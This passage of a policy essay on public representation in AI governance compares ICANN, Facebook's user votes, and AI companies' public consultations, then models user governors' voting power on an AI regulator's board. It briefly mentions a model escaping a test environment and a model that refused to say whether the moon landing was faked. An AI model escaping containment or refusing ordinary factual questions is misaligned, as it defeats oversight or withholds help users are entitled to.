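| Choice | The Commission appoints members, who elect their co-chairs | Groups signed themselves up, but the AI Office chose the drafters | Organisations speak for themselves; nobody elects them |
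| Agenda | Formal opinions only on request | Comments on drafts that others wrote | Anyone could send proposals |
| Vote | Only inside the forum | None | None, and no binding decisions |
| Means | Members can attend online | Free and online, but with short deadlines | Outside funders paid some travel |
| Remedy | The Ombudsman can investigate the Commission | The Ombudsman can investigate the Commission | None |

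### Are elected governments enough?

Someone who believes in representative government could see nothing wrong with the arrangements in this table. Europeans elected the Parliament that passed the AI Act, and Australians can vote Albanese out. A user seat would give its holder's supporters an extra say. ICANN's experience also suggests that a few active people can end up controlling such seats. Unlike a government, which answers to all voters, a consumer group answers to its own members. On this view, if the code is too weak, voters should elect a stricter Parliament.

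The code's history partly supports this argument. Elected politicians had more standing than anyone else to object that the drafters were rewriting the law, and some protections returned after they did. But they had to object from outside, by letter, while unelected experts and companies worked out what the law would mean in practice. Although voters had representatives in Parliament when it passed the Act, they had none among the chairs who later moved discrimination to the optional list.

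Voters have even less to judge when governments act without passing laws. The White House accord and SAFA did not go through Congress. In Britain, a parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026).

Elections also give people no vote over foreign officials, so Australians had no say in choosing the Americans who might have supervised OpenAI before its agent reached an Australian health website. Australia's government could respond because AI companies want to enter its market, but a small, poor country could not count on the same leverage. International bodies can help, and the EU has backed a plan by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. Uuk (2026), in *The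 EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes American resistance to such rules. A seat on an international body also gives citizens little representation if their government does not hold free elections.

The worry that users' representatives would distort democracy is serious if they could overrule elected officials. It is much weaker if they could only raise a subject and demand a reasoned answer, because officials would still decide. Choosing citizens' panels by lot would also avoid favouring people who belong to organisations.

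The argument that unelected voices distort democracy also applies to companies. Nobody elected Google or Microsoft to help write Europe's code, yet developers had regular private workshops with its drafters. By that reasoning, leaving out consumer groups while the developers stay would distort democracy more.

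## Can public consultations and citizens' assemblies steer AI companies?

Several AI companies have asked the public how their products should behave, mostly without any law requiring it. A company might want to know, for example, whether an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, may spend the user's money without asking each time. These companies have used four main methods, which bring in very different groups of people.

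An AI company could invite open comment, as ICANN does, but it would hear mostly from people who already follow the subject and have the time or a financial reason to write.

An opinion survey avoids this by questioning a sample chosen to match the population. But many respondents will be thinking about agents for the first time, and the wording can change the result. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The majority is clear, but a company could not work out from these figures how much to slow down. Mentioning a trade-off in the question helps a little. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if these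 slowed AI development, though the question did not specify by how much.

On Polis, an open-source platform for online voting, participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and can add to the agenda by writing new ones for others to vote on. Someone could propose that AI agents should ask before any purchase over $50, which the company may not have considered. The result is only as representative as the group the company invites.

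The fourth method is an assembly chosen by lot. Organisers invite people at random and balance the group so that it resembles the population. Members read briefings, question experts and discuss the subject before making recommendations. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls the random selection "sortition" and the group a "mini-public". An organised campaign can't pack the assembly because it doesn't choose the members, but people can decline the invitation, and those who work nights or have small children have more reason to. In a variant called deliberative polling, organisers survey participants before and after the discussions to see how their views change, and the group does not have to agree on a recommendation.

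### Facebook's votes

Facebook once went further than any of these methods. Its rules made user votes on changes to its terms and privacy policy binding if more than 30% of users took part, and advisory otherwise.

The first vote, in April 2009, was on new versions of these documents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), 0.32% of roughly 200 million users voted, or about 640,000 people, and three-quarters of them preferred the new versions. The vote needed 60 million participants to be binding. Facebook waived the threshold and accepted the result, which it had wanted. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that the company also promised to lower the threshold, and that researchers had called the vote "democracy theatre".

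The threshold was still 30% in June 2012, when 342,632 of more than 900 million users voted. About 87% wanted to keep the existing rules, but Facebook adopted the new ones, according to its statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

That November, Facebook proposed further changes, including an end to user voting. More than 20,000 comments triggered a vote on them, according to The Daily Dot. Facebook's announcement, *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), reported that 589,141 of 668,872 voters, or 88%, wanted to keep the old rules. The result would have been binding only if about 300 million people had voted, roughly 450 times the actual turnout. Facebook ended the votes. It had told users that the system encouraged "the quantity of comments over their quality" (AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012)).

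About as many people voted in December 2012 as in 2009, but Facebook had five times as many users, so a threshold set as a percentage of users had become harder to reach. ICANN's much higher turnout of 44% in 2000 counted only people who had signed up to vote.

Facebook had a fair reason to set some threshold, since a few hundred thousand organised users should not decide for a billion. But it would have learned more about its users' views from a random sample of 1,000 than from the 668,872 who chose to vote. Because users had never come close to reaching the threshold, keeping it let Facebook hold votes with little risk of having to obey them.

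### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly on written principles that the company calls a constitution. In the original method, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns to give answers like the ones picked. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write an alternative constitution.

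In the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey firm recruited 1,002 Americans who matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants voted on statements on Polis and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They wrote 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

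To choose among these, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group likely to agree with it by the share of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed, the score would be 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, even though about three-quarters of all participants agreed. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed strong support in both groups. This protects minorities, but it also drops the most disputed subjects, on which a company most needs guidance.

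About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The researchers then trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine measures. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

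Little of this reached the product. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that in 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, on understanding and accommodating people with disabilities, and kept most of its earlier ones. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, 79-page constitution. It said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but mentioned no public process.

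In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that Anthropic proved public input was feasible and then ignored the evidence. But Anthropic did adopt one principle from the public. Abiri also treats the 50% overlap between the two lists of principles as 50% divergence, though lists can differ in emphasis without conflicting. Abiri's main complaint still holds, because Anthropic had a tested method for gathering public input, gave no sign of using it for a far more important document, and did not have to explain why.

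### What OpenAI asked

OpenAI started by paying others to design methods for public input. In 2023 its Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. The call for applications, quoted in Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes*, described the projects as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who advised the programme, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

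In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries to check its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four possible replies to each of between five and twenty prompts that OpenAI had selected, and gave their reasons, but did not review the document itself. An OpenAI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

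The researchers turned these gaps into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. They worried, for example, that looser rules might allow large-scale political manipulation. This is a sensible reason for caution, but participants had not considered it because the survey had them judge each reply in isolation. OpenAI notes that participants did not see the criteria others had written, so they could not learn from one another. The company also did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

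### Meta and the industry-wide forum

Meta gave participants more time to learn. In 2022, it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It later ran two forums on generative AI. The first had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, and the second had more than 1,000. According to Tech Policy Press, a recurring result was that people were open to many uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed.

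In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a joint forum on AI agents for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people from the United States and India read briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups online. Academics and civil-society groups checked the briefings for balance. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to those uses with safeguards, such as a rule that the user must approve the final step.

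The companies chose the subject. The lab's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, invited views on questions "the AI industry is considering". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists the findings and calls the forum a possible blueprint for further discussion, but names no product Meta changed or promise it made. Meta may have acted on the findings without announcing it, but participants have no way to tell. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the founders of SAFA, did not take part. The lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

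All these surveys and forums were about how a product should behave. None asked participants whether a company should release a model that could help someone build a weapon, or what test result should stop a release. The sponsors were also free to ignore the answers.

### Can lay people judge technical questions?

Some release questions need specialists. Working out how a model escaped from a test environment takes expertise, speed and sometimes secret information, and a randomly chosen group that meets over several weekends has none of these.

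Scientific training, however, gives nobody special authority to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. Austin quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. Altman was explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict safeguards differs from Anthropic's.

There is some evidence that lay people can weigh such trade-offs once they have had time to prepare. Participants in the forum on agents separated tasks by risk and named the safeguards that would change their minds. In Anthropic's experiment, principles written by lay people did no measurable harm to the model's abilities. Outside AI, Tech Policy Press counts more than 200 citizens' assemblies on climate policy, a subject with at least as much difficult science, though an assembly that finishes its work has not necessarily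 reached a good answer.

A stricter test compares people who deliberate with similar people who do not. The Stanford lab did this in October 2025 in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, where 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law. Even with perfectly random samples, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points for the national group and nearly fourteen for the Colorado group. The law deals with algorithms that make decisions about people, so the exercise provides little evidence about frontier models.

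The experience of Huang and colleagues suggests that public consultations on AI should not be rushed. In their pilots, people who knew nothing about generative AI gave poor data even after attempts to teach them, so the researchers screened such people out of the main experiment. They considered the effect on the sample small because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but AI can also affect the other 42%. The researchers recommended more teaching and more time for deliberation in places where few people know the technology.

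### Framing, follow-up and cost

Whoever sets an assembly's question has great influence over the answer, even when the briefings are balanced. An assembly asked which safeguards AI agents need has little chance to conclude that companies should not sell agents yet. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews exercises that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned themselves, so each sponsor had a product to defend. Governments can have the same problem. Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its 2024 presidency of the EU Council, after negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act.

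A company that dislikes the result of a consultation or assembly can ignore it. The participants will have gone home, and nobody has a continuing mandate to ask a year later what happened. ICANN's At-Large has many faults, but its members are still there the following year and have a record of what they asked for.

Cost is a weak objection to an online forum of 500 people, especially when six large companies split the bill. It matters much more for a worldwide assembly that meets in person, which would also take years. Landemore accepts this and proposes three stages. First, AI companies would use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a global constitution for AI within months. People would then test and correct the draft by deliberating online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could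 approve or replace the draft.

The first stage has the most problems. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that 25 leading models often held more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. A company's model would also be summarising the public's opinion of that company. And people may not answer even when a company can reach them. Fewer than one in a thousand Facebook users voted in December 2012. Anthropic had some success in 2025, when an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But they were all users, and people who avoid AI or have no access to it may want quite different rules.

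### An assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should be developed, a question the companies have not put to the public. They compare AI developers to hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each would rather share the stag, but will chase a hare if he suspects the others are about to leave. Similarly, a company or country might slow down if it trusted its rivals to do so too. Outside evaluators can check who is keeping to the agreed pace, but if the companies hire them and define the danger thresholds, rivals and foreign governments have little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang therefore want the assembly to be independent of both companies and governments.

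This would deal with the framing problem, because no developer would write the question. But the assembly would still depend on evaluators for its facts and on governments to put its recommendations into effect. Hendrix reports that the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, so an assembly that recommended one would start without the support of the government that matters most to American developers.

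Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier made a more direct proposal. According to Democracy Without Borders, they suggested adding a citizens' assembly with members from around the world to OpenAI's appointed board, or replacing the appointed members with it. Unlike a consultation, this could give people chosen by lot a formal vote inside a company. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by several research and civil-society groups, instead seeks a place in international talks. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue.

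### The five-part test

Selection by lot gives the public no *choice* in the test's sense, because nobody picks an assembly's members or can remove them. The members may still resemble the public much better than elected representatives do. The lack of choice is partly deliberate, because it also stops companies and campaigns from picking the members.

Companies have kept nearly all control of the agenda. Anthropic's participants could add statements, but only about how a chatbot should behave. Facebook's users had a little more power because enough comments could force a vote, but only on changes that Facebook had proposed.

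Facebook is also the only one of these companies that offered users a binding vote, but turnout never came near the required threshold. At the others, staff decided what to adopt.

The forums do best on *means*. Stanford gave participants vetted briefings, access to experts and time to talk, probably more preparation than most voters in ICANN's 2000 election had. This support ends with the event, though participants might later want to check what the company did.

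None of these exercises gives participants a *remedy*. Facebook promised to lower its threshold but did not, and its users had no independent body to complain to. Three years later, 589,141 votes were cast to keep the old rules, including the right to vote, but Facebook abolished that right because turnout fell short of the same threshold.

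## Which lessons from ICANN carry over, and what design would follow?

In early 2026, three people who knew ICANN well argued about what AI bodies could learn from it. Their exchange appeared on CircleID, a website for people who work on internet infrastructure.

### Three views of ICANN

Chris McElroy, a search-marketing consultant who had served in several ICANN working groups, started the argument in February with *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, a CircleID article made up mostly of questions. He asked, for example, whether the lack of a central root makes AI harder or easier to govern, and what could bind AI developers if ICANN's accountability was "mostly performative". In the comments, he wrote that ICANN took public input but never let it interfere with its plans, and that everyone would be in trouble if AI governance went the same way. He admitted some bias,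 because he and others had created domain endings on rival roots and ICANN later invited other people to apply for them.

Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford who once chaired At-Large's Asia-Pacific organisation, replied in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that ICANN grew out of conditions that AI lacks. The US government wanted to give up the naming system, the engineers who built it were used to open debate, and fees on domain names could pay for public participation. People also wanted a single internet, but hardly anyone wants a single AI. Mok disputed the claim that ICANN's accountability was performative, but he thought companies and governments had captured AI rule-making from the outset and left no room for civil society.

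Sophia Bekele, who won her case over .africa but did not get the domain, criticised Mok for presenting ICANN as a model and said the record of independent reviews contradicted him. She wants an AI institution that can examine staff misconduct as well as board decisions, hear evidence that procedural rules would otherwise exclude, keep a public record, and let developing countries help write the rules.

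Mok corrected this on 7 March, saying he had argued that ICANN could not be a model for AI because ICANN, for all its faults, had included civil society from the beginning and AI governance had not. Bekele replied that Mok had called ICANN a "potential model" in a LinkedIn post in July 2024, and quoted the passage. The words are Sam Altman's, from a *Washington Post* article that *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reported on, so Mok was presumably quoting him. The suggestion to copy ICANN therefore came from the head of a company that is now helping to found SAFA.

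Mok is right that ICANN's founders reserved board seats for users, while the companies planning AI bodies have reserved none. But ICANN's board later abolished those seats, so an early promise gives users little protection if insiders can withdraw it. Bekele's cases are about what happens later, when someone complains. A good design has to deal with both problems, and neither writer thinks copying ICANN would do that.

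*Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (Mok, May 2026) asks whether governments could instead develop "regulations with multistakeholder characteristics". The phrase is useful because most of the mechanisms ICANN tried would also work inside a public regulator.

### Where the comparison breaks down

ICANN's *Mission, Commitments and Core Values* limits the organisation to keeping the internet's names and numbers stable and secure. The bylaws forbid ICANN to regulate the services that use those names and numbers. An AI body has no such natural boundary, since the same model can write software, advise patients and help a hacker. This makes representation harder, because a few seats cannot speak for everyone with an interest. It also makes representation more important, because the body will often have to weigh benefits to one group against dangers to another.

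Founders could keep the mission narrow by limiting it to catastrophic risks, as Google proposes. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), two of them former chief AI officials at US government agencies, warn against this in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They argue that the public would not trust a body that measured what companies and security agencies fear but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Their plan is one of the few that would reserve seats for public interest organisations, though it does not specify who would choose the people in them.

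ICANN's power comes from its control of the root, and AI has no equivalent. In a comment on McElroy's CircleID article, Mark Datysgeld pointed out that anyone can copy an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public), retrain it, and run it on a home computer with a good graphics card. Governments can still control the supply of computing power and the main distribution platforms, but he doubted that this would stop people from finding other routes. Any AI body would therefore share, to some extent, SAFA's weakness that a developer could leave.

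Competition gives AI customers some influence without a seat in rule-making bodies, since they can switch chatbots more easily than a charity can give up an old .org address. But it does not help people who never chose the product. Austin lists cyberattacks and risks to children among the harms that have already occurred. Such harms are the strongest reason to give the public a place in making AI rules, but they also make the electorate hardest to define, because the people at risk may not be customers of any AI company.

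Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than it was at ICANN. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset, whereas tests of frontier models soon will. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Because the public will have fewer ways to check the body's work, the public needs its own representative among the people who see the evidence.

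ICANN's policy-making is also too slow for AI, even when everyone agrees. At ALAC's request, ICANN published a report in December 2008 on people who lost domain names by failing to renew them (ICANN, *At-Large Expired Registration Recovery Policy Workspace*, 2012). In July 2011 the GNSO Council, which runs policy for generic names, unanimously backed protections that included at least three notices and at least eight days to renew after expiry (GNSO Council, 2011). The board approved them that October. In December 2012 ICANN was still taking comments on the final wording, and ALAC was arguing that the rules should cover resellers, through whom many individuals buy their names.

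By contrast, Hassabis's plan allows up to 30 days to test a model before release. A petition period like the Empowered Community's 21 days would take up most of that time. So users could not sensibly vote on each release, but they could help decide in advance which test results should block a release, or how quickly developers must report accidents.

In *FW* (Crépin-Leblond, 2026), a mailing-list discussion of Mok's article, Alejandro Pisanty of Mexico's national university compared AI with tobacco and pollution. He wrote that powerful industries first deny the problem, then deny responsibility, then accept the weakest regulation they can get, and finally try to weaken or capture the regulator. If he is right, outsiders have the most leverage while AI companies still fear stricter regulation.

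### Who chooses the user governors

In the 2000 election ICANN could not identify its electorate, and national recruitment drives shaped the result in two regions. An AI body could avoid this by using two electorates whose members it can identify. Organisations with verified memberships, such as consumer associations, trade unions and patients' groups, could elect one user governor. A panel drawn by lot from the whole population, including people who never use AI, could choose the other. If the panel served for two years, it could also question its governor and replace one who did badly, unlike a one-off assembly.

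This would cost more than asking the board to pick someone, because staff would have to check membership lists and recruit, pay and brief several hundred panel members. The best objections are that most people still could not vote, and that a few association officers might trade the seat among themselves, as critics say happens in At-Large. Term limits would help with the second problem. FINRA limits its governors to two consecutive three-year terms, and a user seat could have the same rule.

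A national panel would also exclude people abroad who live with the effects of American models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest seats for allied governments, which would help some of these people but not citizens of poorer countries outside those alliances. ICANN's five regions did better on this point.

### Getting a subject on to the agenda

ALAC can require a study of an issue but cannot force a policy decision. Under ICANN's *Annex A*, which sets out how the organisation makes policy for generic names, a request from the board starts a policy process without a vote. A request from an advisory committee leads to a preliminary report within 45 days, and the GNSO's *PDP Manual* (2026) confirms that the council cannot prevent that report. The process continues only if the council votes for it. ALAC succeeded on expired names because the council agreed.

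User governors on an AI body should be able to force a vote on a subject. They might have the right to raise four subjects a year. Staff would report on each within 45 days, and the board would then have to vote at its next meeting and publish its reasons. A nurse who thought developers were hiding too many errors in hospitals would need to convince a user governor's office rather than the companies or the government.

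This takes staff time that might otherwise go to an urgent danger, so the yearly limit matters. The board could vote no every time, but it would have to do so on the record, and a government or a newspaper could then ask why.

### A threshold that one group can reach

ALAC's petitions failed because it needed another group's support before anyone had to discuss its complaint. Facebook's 30% threshold was even less realistic. Both organisations could point to a power that users could not use in practice.

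The number of supporters needed to use a power should depend on what the power does. User governors should be able to open a hearing, demand reasons or impose a short delay without anyone's permission, while overturning a decision should still take a majority of the board. This would make every contested decision take somewhat longer. More seriously, a developer could lobby the user governors to hold up a rule that suited its competitors, or a delay could leave people exposed to a known danger. Emergency restrictions on a model should therefore take effect at once, with any hearing afterwards.

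### Staff, money and secret evidence

At-Large depends on ICANN's money, and Auerbach had to sue ICANN for access to its records. User governors on an AI body would need their own office, with a budget that the board could not cut in response to criticism. Nguyen and colleagues want multiyear agreements that tie companies' funding of evaluators to model access, so that companies can't quietly withdraw one or the other. The same agreements could protect the user governors' office.

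Expertise would be the main expense. Thomas puts the annual pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million. At that rate, a team of six, the size of At-Large's staff in 2017, would cost about $6 million a year. A smaller office with two engineers, a lawyer and an organiser could probably do the work for much less, because it would check the body's evidence rather than repeat its tests.

Some staff and both governors would need security clearances. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details. The user governors should see all three. They could then tell the public whether a rating matched the evidence without revealing how a model might help someone build a weapon.

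The strongest objection is that this would turn representatives into insiders. A governor who works among specialists and cannot repeat what she has read may come to think like them, and her electors would have to take much of what she said on trust. No design removes this problem completely, but publishing her votes and limiting her term would at least give her electors something to judge.

### A complaint that can stop a decision

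Complaining to ICANN's own board is cheap, but taking a complaint to outside arbitrators is expensive. An AI body should offer a process that is both cheap and independent. People could send a short written complaint, free of charge, to an adjudicator whom the board could not dismiss. Organisations could complain on behalf of people who had each suffered a small harm, without having to prove a loss of their own.

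*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that people disagree about what the public interest requires, so any attempt to align AI companies with it needs a way for the public to challenge their decisions. This is a reason to value complaints even against a well-meaning board.

The remedy must also do more than the one Namecheap got. The adjudicator should be able to suspend a decision while the board reconsiders it, with a deadline for both. Timing is crucial with open-weight models because nobody can recall published copies. The rules should also say that using one route does not close another, to prevent the problem that kept Bekele's evidence out of court.

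Under a statute, such rulings could bind every developer. SAFA would have to rely on contracts, as ICANN does, and ask its members to promise in advance to obey them.

Allowing complaints would cause delay, which was also Frazier's objection to close supervision of a private regulator. Delay is a good reason to keep the adjudicator away from technical judgements and to set short deadlines, but a weaker reason to rule out complaints, since developers in Thomas's design can already appeal three times.

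### How much are two votes worth?

A simple model shows why user seats need these other powers. Suppose a board has 23 governors, with 10 from industry, 11 independents and 2 users. Each governor votes yes or no, and 12 votes decide. This board closely resembles FINRA's. FINRA's page lists 10 industry seats, 11 public seats and one for the chief executive, so the 12 public governors that Thomas counts presumably include the chief executive. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) allows for up to 25 members.

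Assume the two user governors always vote together, and each of the other 21 is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. The user pair is decisive when 10 or 11 of the others vote yes, because the proposal then passes with the pair's support and fails without it. The other 21 governors can vote in 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways. Exactly 10 vote yes in 352,716 of these, and exactly 11 vote yes in another 352,716.

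(352,716 + 352,716) ÷ 2,097,152 = 33.6%

If the industry governors vote as a bloc and all 10 vote yes, the pair is decisive only when at most one independent also votes yes. That happens in 1 + 11 = 12 of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways the 11 independents can vote.

12 ÷ 2,048 = 0.6%

The result is the same if industry votes no, because then 10 or 11 independents must vote yes. On a board that made 100 decisions a year, the pair would decide about 34 of them in the first case and fewer than one in the second.

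Both sets of assumptions are crude. Industry governors may well disagree with one another, since Thomas expects each developer to favour rules that cost its rivals more. The independents are unlikely to vote at random. At least two of FINRA's 11 public governors used to be senior executives at securities firms, and two others ran the SEC's trading division. People with similar careers may lean the same way. The table shows how much this matters.

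| Assumption about the other 21 governors | Share of votes in which the user pair is decisive |
|---|---|
| All vote at random | 34% |
| Industry votes as a bloc; independents vote at random | 0.6% |
| Industry votes as a bloc; each independent has an 80% chance of opposing it | 32% |
| Industry and the independents each vote as a bloc, and each bloc is equally likely to vote yes or no | 50% |

User votes therefore count most when nearly all the independents oppose the industry. But the 11 independents would have a majority on a 21-seat board without user seats, and adding those seats means they need one more vote. The user governors could side with industry instead, which is more likely if only AI companies' customers choose them. This is another reason to include non-users in the electorate.

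Under an alternative rule, the user governors could postpone any non-emergency decision once, for 14 days, and the board would have to publish its reasons before voting again. If a two-thirds majority, 16 of the 23, could refuse the delay, a united industry would need at least six of the 11 independents to refuse it. If the independents voted at random, industry would get those votes half the time. The delay would therefore survive in 50% of cases, even on the assumption that made the two user governors' votes almost worthless.

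The power to delay a measure is weaker than a decisive vote, because the board can wait two weeks and pass it anyway. ICANN's history suggests that a delay is still worth having when outsiders can use the time. Opponents of the .org sale had five months to campaign before the board refused to approve it. ICANN also offers a precedent for published reasons. If its board rejects a policy that the generic-names organisation recommends, the board must explain why in writing and discuss the decision with the organisation's council.

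The powers to vote and to delay decisions work better together, because a governor with a vote attends the meetings and gets the same papers as everyone else. If delays were limited to four a year, they would hold up the board for at most eight weeks in total, and never in an emergency.
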